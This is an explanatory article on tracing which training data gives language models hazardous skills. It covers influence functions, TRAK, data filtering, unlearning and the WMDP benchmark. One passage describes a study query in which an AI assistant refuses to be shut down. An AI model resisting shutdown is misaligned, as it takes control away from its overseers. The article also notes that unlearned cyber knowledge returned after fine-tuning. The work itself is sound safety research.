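# Tracing which training data gives a model a hazardous skill

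## What it means for data to give a model a skill

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text from a very large corpus. Most of what the model can do comes from that corpus, including some abilities its developers don't want it to have. A hazardous skill is an ability that would help someone cause serious harm, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. Developers want to know which parts of the corpus give a model such a skill, and whether a model trained without those parts would lack the skill but still be good at ordinary biology.

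Two lines of research are relevant to this question. In one, researchers estimate how much each piece of training data changed the finished model. In the other, they train models with the suspect text removed or treated differently, then test what the models can no longer do. The two developed largely separately until 2025 and 2026, when researchers began to apply the estimates to the removal experiments.

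### How a model learns from text

A model reads and writes text as a string of tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. At every position it gives a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures how badly these predictions fit a text: take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and average over the text. For a document of T tokens,

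loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

A token adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and about 3.9 if the model gave it 2%. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps that reduce the loss.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses a very broad corpus. Annealing, also called midtraining, is a shorter late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then annealed them on another 50 billion with a larger share of instructional and specialist text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as getting the model to follow instructions. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can fine-tune the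 model, and doing so to restore a skill that the developers removed is called adversarial fine-tuning.

### The counterfactual definition

Suppose a model answers questions about virus genetics well, and its corpus contains ten thousand papers on the subject. The papers gave the model this skill to the extent that it would have been worse at answering the questions if it had been trained without them. This claim compares the model with a second one, trained without the papers, that usually does not exist.

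Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, put the idea into a formula. Where the change to the training data is the removal of example k, it reads

influence of k on q = E[ B(q; model trained without k) − B(q; model trained on everything) ]

Here q is the query, the behaviour being traced, and B is a number that measures it, most often the loss on chosen test items. E is an average over the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data with different random starting values produce slightly different models.

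The formula doesn't specify which number represents the behaviour, how the data changes, or how the second model is trained. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested these choices on an image classifier small enough that they could compute the influences without approximation. The ranking of training examples changed when they replaced the loss with the classifier's raw score for the right answer, and also when they gave an example extra weight instead of removing it. The ranking from one further training step had almost nothing in common with the ranking from training until the model had completely settled again. Two methods can therefore disagree about which data mattered most even if both are carried out correctly.

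Removing text about biological threats raises the same choices. The corpus is now smaller, so the second model must either train on fewer tokens or make up the difference with other text or repetition. O'Brien and colleagues let their filtered models go slightly more than once through the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same 550 billion tokens. This is sensible, because a model with less training might do worse at biology for reasons unrelated to the missing biology papers. However, it means that their result does not show exactly what would have happened if the text had simply been missing.

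### Subject, estimated effect and retraining

Searching by subject takes the least computation of any way to look for the responsible data. A list of keywords or a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, flags documents about the hazardous topic, and filtering removes them before training. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. But a classifier selects documents by topic, while the definition above depends on how a document changes the model. A classifier could flag a newspaper article on the history of weapons treaties that teaches the model nothing dangerous, and miss a paper on laboratory methods that teaches it a good deal.

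*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution as measuring the influence of each training entity on a model's behaviour, where an entity may be a token, a document, a group of documents or a whole domain. Most methods use an existing model's internal quantities to estimate, without retraining it, how it would have behaved if a given document had been left out. Influence functions are the best-known family of these methods. Each document receives a score, and a large score is a prediction that training without that document would substantially change the model's behaviour.

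In data ablation, researchers retrain a model without some of the data and measure which abilities the new model lacks. Because this tests the data's effect directly, attribution specialists use it as the standard for judging other approaches. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes two common checks. In the first, researchers retrain without one example and compare the actual change with the predicted one. In the second, they retrain without the top-ranked examples and check whether the behaviour goes away. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) applies the second check to planted falsehoods, in which one country has been swapped for another. It tests whether a model still repeats the falsehood about an entity after retraining without the ten documents that an attribution method ranked highest for that entity.

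Ablations take a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 single examples from a training set of 1,024 short sequences, using the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Removing one example changes so little that the randomness of training can hide the effect, so the experiment used 50 random seeds, with the same starting values and data order within each seed. This took 2,550 training runs. With a large model, a developer may be able to do only one extra run, or none. Ablations at that scale have to remove a big block of text at once, and someone has to choose the block beforehand.

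### Two documents with the same fact

Saving compute is not the only reason to remove big blocks. Suppose exactly two documents in a corpus, A and B, state a certain fact, and either is enough for the model to learn it. The query is a question with a single-token answer. The probabilities are invented, and the losses are calculated from them using the formula above.

| Training corpus | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
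|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90% | 0.11 |
| Without A | 90% | 0.11 |
| Without B | 90% | 0.11 |
| Without A and B | 2% | 3.91 |

Removing only document A or only document B has no effect, so their individual effects sum to zero. But removing both raises the loss by 3.80, and the model loses the fact. Someone who tested the documents one at a time, even with perfect ablations, would conclude that neither had taught the model anything.

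Adding up the effects of removing each document separately can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose document A holds the first half of a procedure and document B holds the second half, and each half is useless alone. Removing either document then has the full effect of 3.80, so the separate effects add up to 7.60, twice the effect of removing both.

The effect of a group of documents is not always the sum of the effects of its members. This is a result of training itself and not a flaw in a particular estimator, but attribution methods mostly ignore it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that the usual procedure scores each document separately and selects the highest-scoring ones, which takes little compute but ignores interactions between documents. Deng and colleagues likewise note that work on groups often assumes the effects add up.

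Repetition also makes attribution harder in practice. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they knew exactly which documents stated each one, and tested whether attribution methods could find those documents. With one document per fact, the method TRAK recovered about 90% of them and another method, EK-FAC, recovered 70%. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC recovered 45%.

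Yu and colleagues put much of the blame for the low scores on the methods, which average over every token of a document when only a few tokens carry the fact. They have good evidence for this. Changing the loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised one simple method's score from 1% to 100% at fifty documents per fact. But their benchmark counts a document as a correct find because it states the fact. Removing one of fifty such documents should change almost nothing, so a score near zero would be right under the strict counterfactual definition. Finding all the documents that support a skill is a different task from finding those whose individual removal would weaken it, and the first is usually the useful one for someone who wants to remove the skill. Knowledge about dangerous pathogens is spread over papers, textbooks and web pages that repeat one another, much as in the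 fifty-document case.

### Measuring a hazardous skill

All of this requires a way to measure how much of the skill a model has. The usual measure is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) with 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The biology questions cover six topics, including dual-use virology, the history of biological weapons, and research on enhanced pathogens.

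The word "proxy" matters. A public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help people build weapons. The questions therefore cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous part, lies close to it or forms one component of it, and the team threw out whatever its experts flagged as sensitive. It did keep 122 of the rejected biology questions for a private check. Zephyr-7B, an open model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team had suppressed its weapons-related knowledge. That is decent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive ones, though from a single small model, and both sets are multiple-choice exams. (The format also leaves room for shortcuts that let a model guess well without the knowledge.)

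A model that can answer exam questions about a task may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-3, then the leading language model, could spell out the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Current models do not make that mistake, but they can still know about something without knowing how to do it. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore treat a low score on their benchmark, WMDP, as a sign that a model probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but they caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. O'Brien and colleagues add that real capability in this area may depend on interpreting images and using software tools, which WMDP does not test.

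Another objection is that attackers are limited mainly by materials and equipment, so knowledge hardly matters. Li, Pan and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen those constraints, and that some kinds of knowledge help attackers get around them. This is a fair reason to measure knowledge, but WMDP cannot measure how much a 20-point drop in score reduces the real danger.

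Attribution methods need a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The number of correct answers does not, so researchers trace the loss on the test items instead, which is a less direct measure of the skill. Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that a badly chosen substitute gives poor attributions even when researchers accurately estimate the training data's influence on it. If a document lowers the loss on WMDP answers, the model may have learned virology from it, or only how exam answers are worded.

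### Neighbouring knowledge and unlearning

Removing a hazardous skill is only worth doing if it spares the neighbouring knowledge, meaning useful knowledge close in subject to the skill, such as general biology or virology. A low score on WMDP does not show this, because a model that had never read any biology would also do badly. Researchers usually measure neighbouring knowledge with parts of MMLU, an exam that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled from practice questions freely available online. It has 15,908 questions, also with four options each, in 57 subjects, including high school biology, college biology, medical genetics and virology.

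Which of these count as neighbours is a matter of judgement. O'Brien and colleagues used the high school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the biology part of WMDP, and used the other 53 subjects to check for damage to unrelated knowledge. The exclusion is understandable, because a virology score that falls along with WMDP could mean either that the hazardous skill was removed or that harmless knowledge was lost. But it leaves the closest neighbours untested, where one would expect the most damage.

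The virology questions in MMLU are a poor test. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts review 100 questions from each subject and found faults in 57% of the virology sample, compared with an estimated 6.49% of the whole exam. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the virology questions. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57% on the full virology sample and 93% on the questions without errors.

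Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a skill. The usual method is to train the model further on a forget set, which covers the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which covers the knowledge to keep. This takes far less compute than filtering the data and pretraining again, but the model has already learned from the text that filtering would have removed.

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced an unlearning method together with WMDP, and their results show that its side effects can be uneven. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing. The model's college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is what guessing would give. Even with a faulty answer key, a drop that large is unlikely to be noise. The method also did not reliably remove the hazardous knowledge.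 The team applied an early version to a related model, and that model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered after they fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set.

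## Estimating the effect of one training example, 2017 to 2022

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its corpus, so each document's effect has to be estimated. Starting in the 1970s, Jaeckel, Cook, Weisberg and other statisticians worked out formulas that estimate, from a fitted model alone, how much it depends on any single data point. They usually worked with datasets of a few dozen points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted these formulas to modern machine learning. Much of the later work on data attribution builds on this method or tries to get around its weaknesses.

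### Deriving the influence function

Write θ for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on an example z. With n training examples, the average training loss is

J(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimize J. Koh and Liang give the example z a little extra weight ε, by adding ε × L(z, θ) to the average, and work out where the minimum moves. Every example already has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.

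The gradient of a function, written ∇, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At a minimum all the slopes are zero. If the extra weight shifts the minimum from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, then

∇J(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

When ε is small, the shift Δ is small too, and the first term is approximately ∇J(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Since θ̂ was a minimum, ∇J(θ̂) is zero and only HΔ remains. In the second term, using θ̂ in place of θ̂ + Δ makes a negligible difference, because ε already makes that term small. This leaves

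HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last step goes from the parameters to the query. A small shift Δ changes the query's loss by about ∇L(q, θ̂) times Δ, or slope times distance. Putting in Δ, and −1/n for ε, gives

change in query loss from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means that the model would do worse on the query if z were removed from the training data. The formula estimates the counterfactual difference defined earlier, using the loss to measure behaviour.

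The rightmost factor, the example's gradient, describes how training on z would change the parameters. An example that the model predicts badly has a large gradient, so outliers tend to get large scores. The leftmost factor, the query's gradient, describes which parameter changes would affect the model's prediction on the query. An example can only have a large influence if training on it would change parameters that this prediction depends on.

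The factor in the middle, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training data. In directions where the training loss rises steeply, many other examples hold the parameters in place, so removing z moves them very little. In a flat direction, z may have been almost the only example holding them in place. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. When they tested the formula without H⁻¹ on a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, it rated every training image with the same label as the query as helpful, although many of them made the model worse on the query.

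### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which it fits to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 using the loss ½(θ − z)² on each number z. The total loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. If the query is the number 10, its loss is ½(4 − 10)² = 18.

The gradient of the loss on a number z is θ − z. For 10 this is −6, both as a training example and as the query, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated effect of removing the training example 10 is therefore

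(1/4) × (−6) × 1 × (−6) = 9

Refitting the model to 1, 2 and 3 moves the mean to 2 and raises the query loss by 14, to ½(2 − 10)² = 32. The estimate has the right direction but is less than two-thirds of the true size.

Two approximations cause the shortfall of 5. The formula uses the curvature of the loss with all four examples present and predicts that θ will move by 1.5. But removing one example also removes a quarter of the curvature, so θ moves by 2, which accounts for 3 of the 5. The other 2 come from treating the query's loss as a straight line, when the actual loss gets steeper as θ moves away from 10.

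| Training example removed | Estimated change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −3.8 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 10 | +9.0 | +14.0 |

All four estimates are too small, but they rank the examples correctly. With a million training examples the errors would be tiny, because removing one example would hardly change the curvature or move the parameter. The errors grow again when someone uses the same formula to predict the effect of removing a large block of data.

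### From a mean to a neural network

For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, far too many to store or invert for a network of any size. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They compute the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient by an iterative procedure, once per query, and then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example. (Language models with billions of parameters later needed rougher approximations of the curvature.)

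A more basic difficulty is that the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with one minimum, and training that has reached it. The loss of a neural network has many minima and many flat directions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any minimum. H may then have no inverse. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of H. This has the same effect as a penalty on moving the parameters away from their current values. Deng and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the estimates is sensitive to λ, and that a good value is hard to choose without knowing the right answers. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inverse by averaging over a range of parameter values.

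In Koh and Liang's own tests on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched those they measured by retraining. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

Koh and Liang also used the method to trace a model's mistakes to its training data. They took hospital records of about 20,000 patients and removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on these records made many mistakes about other children. When they computed influences on one of the mistakes, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's parameters would not have revealed their influence, since 14 of its 127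 input features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

### The fragility objection

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether these results carry over to other networks. They first trained a network to classify iris flowers, keeping it small enough to compute H exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and measured influences was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Error in approximating the inverse of H can't explain these drops, because the inverse was exact, apart from some damping in the network without weight decay.

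With the hardest test image as the query, the correlation on handwritten digits was 0.87 for a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The correlation also varied widely with the query, from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images for the small network.

These results are good evidence that nobody can assume the estimates are accurate for a new network. The cause of the inaccuracy is less clear. Basu and colleagues recommend weight decay, but their figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, are better without it (0.69, against 0.42 with it).

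Basu and colleagues' largest test, on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, is their weakest evidence against influence functions. The correlations were below 0.15, but training on all the images for two more passes changed the loss on one of their two test images by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of one missing image. They acknowledge that retraining gave noisy measurements here and suggest measuring the effect of removing groups of images instead.

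### What the formula computes in a network

Bae, Ng and colleagues replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They accept that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining a network, but argue that they accurately predict a different quantity.

Bae and colleagues divide the gap between the estimate and the result of retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the existing ones. Second, damping keeps the parameters close to where they were. Third, retraining an unfinished network also trains it for longer, which changes its predictions whether or not an example is missing, as Basu and colleagues saw on ImageNet. The fourth and fifth parts are the errors from treating curves as straight lines and from inverting H approximately. In every network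 Bae and colleagues tried, from simple classifiers to a two-layer language model, these two errors contributed less than the other three parts.

They then wrote down the problem that the formula does solve, approximately, for an unfinished network with parameters θˢ. They call its solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the θ that minimises

(1/n) × Σ D(outputs at θ, outputs at θˢ) − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

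D, a Bregman divergence, is zero when the model's outputs on a training example have not changed, and grows as they move away from their original values. The first term therefore keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second pushes the loss on z up. The third is the damping, which keeps the parameters near θˢ. The PBRF is the nearby model that does worse on z but otherwise behaves as much like the current model as possible.

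Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of several classifiers of handwritten digits. They then compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss under retraining and under the PBRF. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
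| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining are probably lower than they would be for influential examples, since a random digit changes a network very little and twenty is a small sample. Still, the agreement with the PBRF is strong for most of the networks, so an influence score has a definite meaning even when training has not converged. Researchers can check a new approximation against the PBRF without retraining from scratch, and they can still use the scores to find mislabelled or unusually influential examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF as its standard for judging estimates of group influence.

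Despite this reply, influence functions remain a poor way to forecast the effect of filtering. A developer who removes text before pretraining then trains the model from scratch, and the table's correlations for that case are near zero. The PBRF looks more like unlearning, which also starts from a trained model and tries to preserve the rest of its behaviour. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more data, and removing a hazardous skill could require removing a lot.

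Deng and colleagues mention another problem, which Hammoudeh and Lowd raised in 2022. By the end of training, a model predicts some of its training text very well, so the gradient on that text is close to zero. The formula then gives the text a low score, even if the model learned something important from it earlier.

### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, a method that tracks influence over the whole course of training. If a model trained on one example at a time, one could measure how far the loss on the query fell after each step and credit that fall to the example just used. The credits for all the examples would add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss.

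Measuring the query's loss after every step is impractical, and real training uses examples in batches. TracIn therefore estimates the credits from gradients. One training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size, so it lowers the query's loss by about η times the product of the two gradients. Developers usually save a few copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and TracIn adds up this product over them:

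TracIn score of z for q = Σ over checkpoints of η × ∇L(q, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)

TracIn does not require inverting a Hessian or training to convergence. Text that the model learned early can still get a high score, because its gradient was large at an early checkpoint. Garima and colleagues also prefer TracIn when the data contain copies. Two identical documents always get the same score, so TracIn can flag both, whereas a method that removes one document at a time would flag neither.

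"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested TracIn by changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to wrong ones and ranking the images by their influence on their own loss, which tends to be high for a wrong label. Inspecting the top 20% of TracIn's ranking would have found more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. This result is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't show that TracIn can predict what happens when data are missing. Each score describes how an example affected the model during one training run and doesn't account for how the other examples would have made up for its absence.

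### Learning the effects from many retrained models

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of training data by training 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each test image, they recorded how strongly each classifier preferred the right label. They then fitted a linear regression to predict this number based on which training images the classifier had seen. The regression, called a datamodel, has one weight per training image, which is that image's attribution score. A penalty in the regression pushes most of the weights to zero.

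The datamodels also predicted the effects of targeted removals. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images that various methods had picked as important to a given test image. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.98. For about half of the test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images caused retrained classifiers to misclassify the image.

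Adding up datamodel weights works well even though the effect of a group of documents often differs from the sum of the individual effects, partly because the regression is fitted on random halves of the corpus. Documents A and B state the same fact, so losing both raises the loss by 3.80 and losing either one alone does nothing. In a random half of the corpus, B is missing about half the time, and A affects the loss only when B is missing. A regression without the penalty would therefore give each document a weight of about 1.90. It would correctly predict a rise of 3.80 from removing both, but wrongly predict a rise of 1.90 from removing A alone. If A and B instead held two halves of one procedure, each useless without the other, the weights would again be 1.90, and the predictions would again be right for the pair and wrong for either document alone.

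Each classifier took only 17 seconds to train on one processor. For large language models, the cost rules the method out.

### The linear datamodeling score

These methods produce different kinds of numbers, and researchers needed a common way to compare them. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which tests how well a method predicts the results of training on different subsets. For one query, it works as follows:

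1. Draw random subsets of the training data, typically each half the size of the whole.
2. Train models on each subset and measure their behaviour on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the measurements.

The final score is the average over many queries. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, with five models per subset to reduce noise from training, and up to 2,000 queries. An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

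The LDS of the influence function is easy to work out for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, because they have only six subsets of half the size. For each subset, the predicted change is the sum of the earlier estimates for the two numbers left out. This ranks the subsets in the same order as the summed scores of the two numbers that remain.

| Numbers kept | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
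|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +7.5 | +18.1 |
| 1 and 3 | +6.0 | +14.0 |
| 2 and 3 | +4.5 | +10.1 |
| 1 and 10 | −4.5 | −7.9 |
| 2 and 10 | −6.0 | −10.0 |
| 3 and 10 | −7.5 | −11.9 |

The two columns have the same order, so the LDS is 1, although some predictions are less than half the true size. A developer can therefore use a method with a high LDS to find which removals would weaken a skill the most, but not how far the skill would fall. Removing random halves is also a mild test, because half of a large corpus still contains about half of the text on any subject, whereas filtering is meant to remove nearly all the text on one subject.

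### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approach the accuracy of datamodels with much less retraining. It treats the network as a linear model near its trained parameters, so that each training example is described by its gradient. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, possibly billions, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to shrink it to a few thousand numbers. This approximately preserves the products between gradients. The matrix that replaces H is then small enough to invert directly. TRAK uses it to compute a product much like the influence function, with the query's gradient on one side and the example's on the other. It then averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

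TRAK also traces the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the loss. The loss bends sharply as a model becomes confident, so a linear model can approximate the log-odds better.

Park and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and on QNLI, where a language model called BERT judges whether a sentence answers a question.

| Method | CIFAR-10: models used | CIFAR-10: LDS | QNLI: models used | QNLI: LDS |
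|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.11 |
| TracIn | 20 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Datamodels | 5,000 | 0.20 | 20,000 | 0.34 |
| TRAK | 20 | 0.27 | 10 | 0.42 |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK if they get enough retrained models. TRAK benefits from averaging over several models, while the influence function had only one. But TracIn used as many models as TRAK on CIFAR-10 and still scored far lower. TRAK's own scores are far below 1. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses its errors mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. It finds that treating the network as linear causes substantial errors but still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones. Projecting the gradients onto too few dimensions can make even that separation unreliable.

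The most relevant test for tracing a skill used a small language model, mT5-small. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on short encyclopedia abstracts, picked facts that it knew only after this training, and looked for the abstracts responsible. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, was much better than TRAK at finding abstracts that stated the fact. They then fine-tuned the model again without the selected abstracts. Removing TRAK's selection lowered accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's selection and 12% for the abstracts that the benchmark's annotators had marked as stating the fact.

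Annotation errors may explain part of the gap, but Park and colleagues doubt they explain all of it. A model can answer a question by combining facts from two abstracts that don't answer it individually, or by learning a pattern, such as how nationality names derive from country names. The experiment covered only 50 questions and a model of 300 million parameters. If the same happens in pretraining, filtering out text about a hazardous subject could remove every document that states a fact and still leave much of the text from which a model learns to produce it.

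## Applying influence functions to language models, 2023 to 2024

By 2023 the leading language models had many billions of parameters, but researchers had tried influence functions only on much smaller networks, the largest of which was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The team came from the University of Toronto and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

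Researchers had to reduce the computation needed for two steps. One was multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse of H, the matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The other was computing a gradient for every piece of training text that might have influenced the query.

### The curvature approximation

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have almost 3 × 10²¹ entries. Koh and Liang's iterative procedure avoids building H, but it can take thousands of steps per query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues replaced this procedure with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

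EK-FAC ignores how parameters in different layers of the network interact. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. They used only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token on its own and hold most of the parameters.

One such layer turns M input numbers into P output numbers using M × P weights. For a single token, the gradient of the weight that joins input i to output j is aᵢ × sⱼ, where aᵢ is the input's value and sⱼ is the slope of the loss at that output. The layer's curvature matrix holds the average product of two such gradients for every pair of weights. If the inputs and the slopes vary independently, this average splits in two:

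average of (aᵢ sⱼ)(aₖ sₗ) ≈ (average of aᵢ aₖ) × (average of sⱼ sₗ)

Suppose M is 1,000 and P is 4,000. The layer then has 4 million weights, and its full curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries. The two averages on the right are matrices with 1 million and 16 million entries, which are easy to store and invert.

The whole calculation has five steps:

1. Run a sample of text through the model and record the inputs and slopes at every layer.
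2. Average their products to fill the two tables, and find the eigenvectors of each. Pairing an eigenvector from one table with an eigenvector from the other gives a direction in which the layer's weights can move.
3. Measure the curvature along each of these directions, as the average squared gradient in that direction. This is the "eigenvalue correction", and it repairs some of the damage done by assuming independence.
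4. Split the query's gradient into components along the directions, divide each component by the curvature there plus the damping constant λ, and recombine them.
5. Multiply the result by the gradient of each candidate training sequence to get that sequence's score.

Only the last two steps depend on the query, so extra queries take little compute. Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against the PBRF, a nearby model that influence functions approximate better than they approximate a retrained one. On small networks and on a language model of 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. It was also more accurate than multiplying the two gradients without a curvature correction. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training, so the check supports the approximation but doesn't show that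 the scores predict what filtering would do.

### Choosing which text to score

Computing gradients for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, and Grosse and colleagues would have had to repeat it for each query. They tried two ways to avoid this. One was to use a keyword search to select the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, and score only those. This took little compute, but it would miss any influential text that used different words.

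Grosse et al. (2023) preferred to score a large unfiltered sample of the training data. A training sequence has the same gradient whatever the query is, so they computed it once and compared it with the gradients of many queries. To fit all the query gradients in memory, they compressed each one, which had little effect on the scores. For most of their results they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the corpus, and they expected the rest to contain sequences more influential than the ones they found.

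### How influence is spread

In the model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But 1% of the several million sequences scanned is still tens of thousands, and each had little influence alone. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making the answer 2.7 times as likely. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many sequences together.

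The results were different for famous quotations. When the query was a passage such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the top sequences all contained near-identical text. This shows that the method can find a direct source when there is one.

The training text with the most influence also changed with the size of the model. For a query about a girl who sells clips to her friends, a word problem, a highly ranked sequence for the 810-million-parameter model was a legal document about clips in a lift accident. One of the largest model's top sequences calculated the average number of friends in a small group. In another query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. The smallest model's top sequences shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing". The largest model's included a story about a man close to dying in a desert and a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer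 is sorry that the crew is leaving. English text also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a query as the models grew.

Simple facts were an exception, since even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer. For other skills, the results suggest that searching by shared words becomes less reliable as models improve. But these are only examples, and people judged each sequence's relevance without retraining a model to check.

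### Word order and single tokens

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential training sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. They tested this with an invented country, the Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Training sequences that gave the office before the name strongly influenced a query in the same order. Sequences that gave the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. Swapping the two languages in an influential sequence of English sentences with Mandarin translations cut its influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

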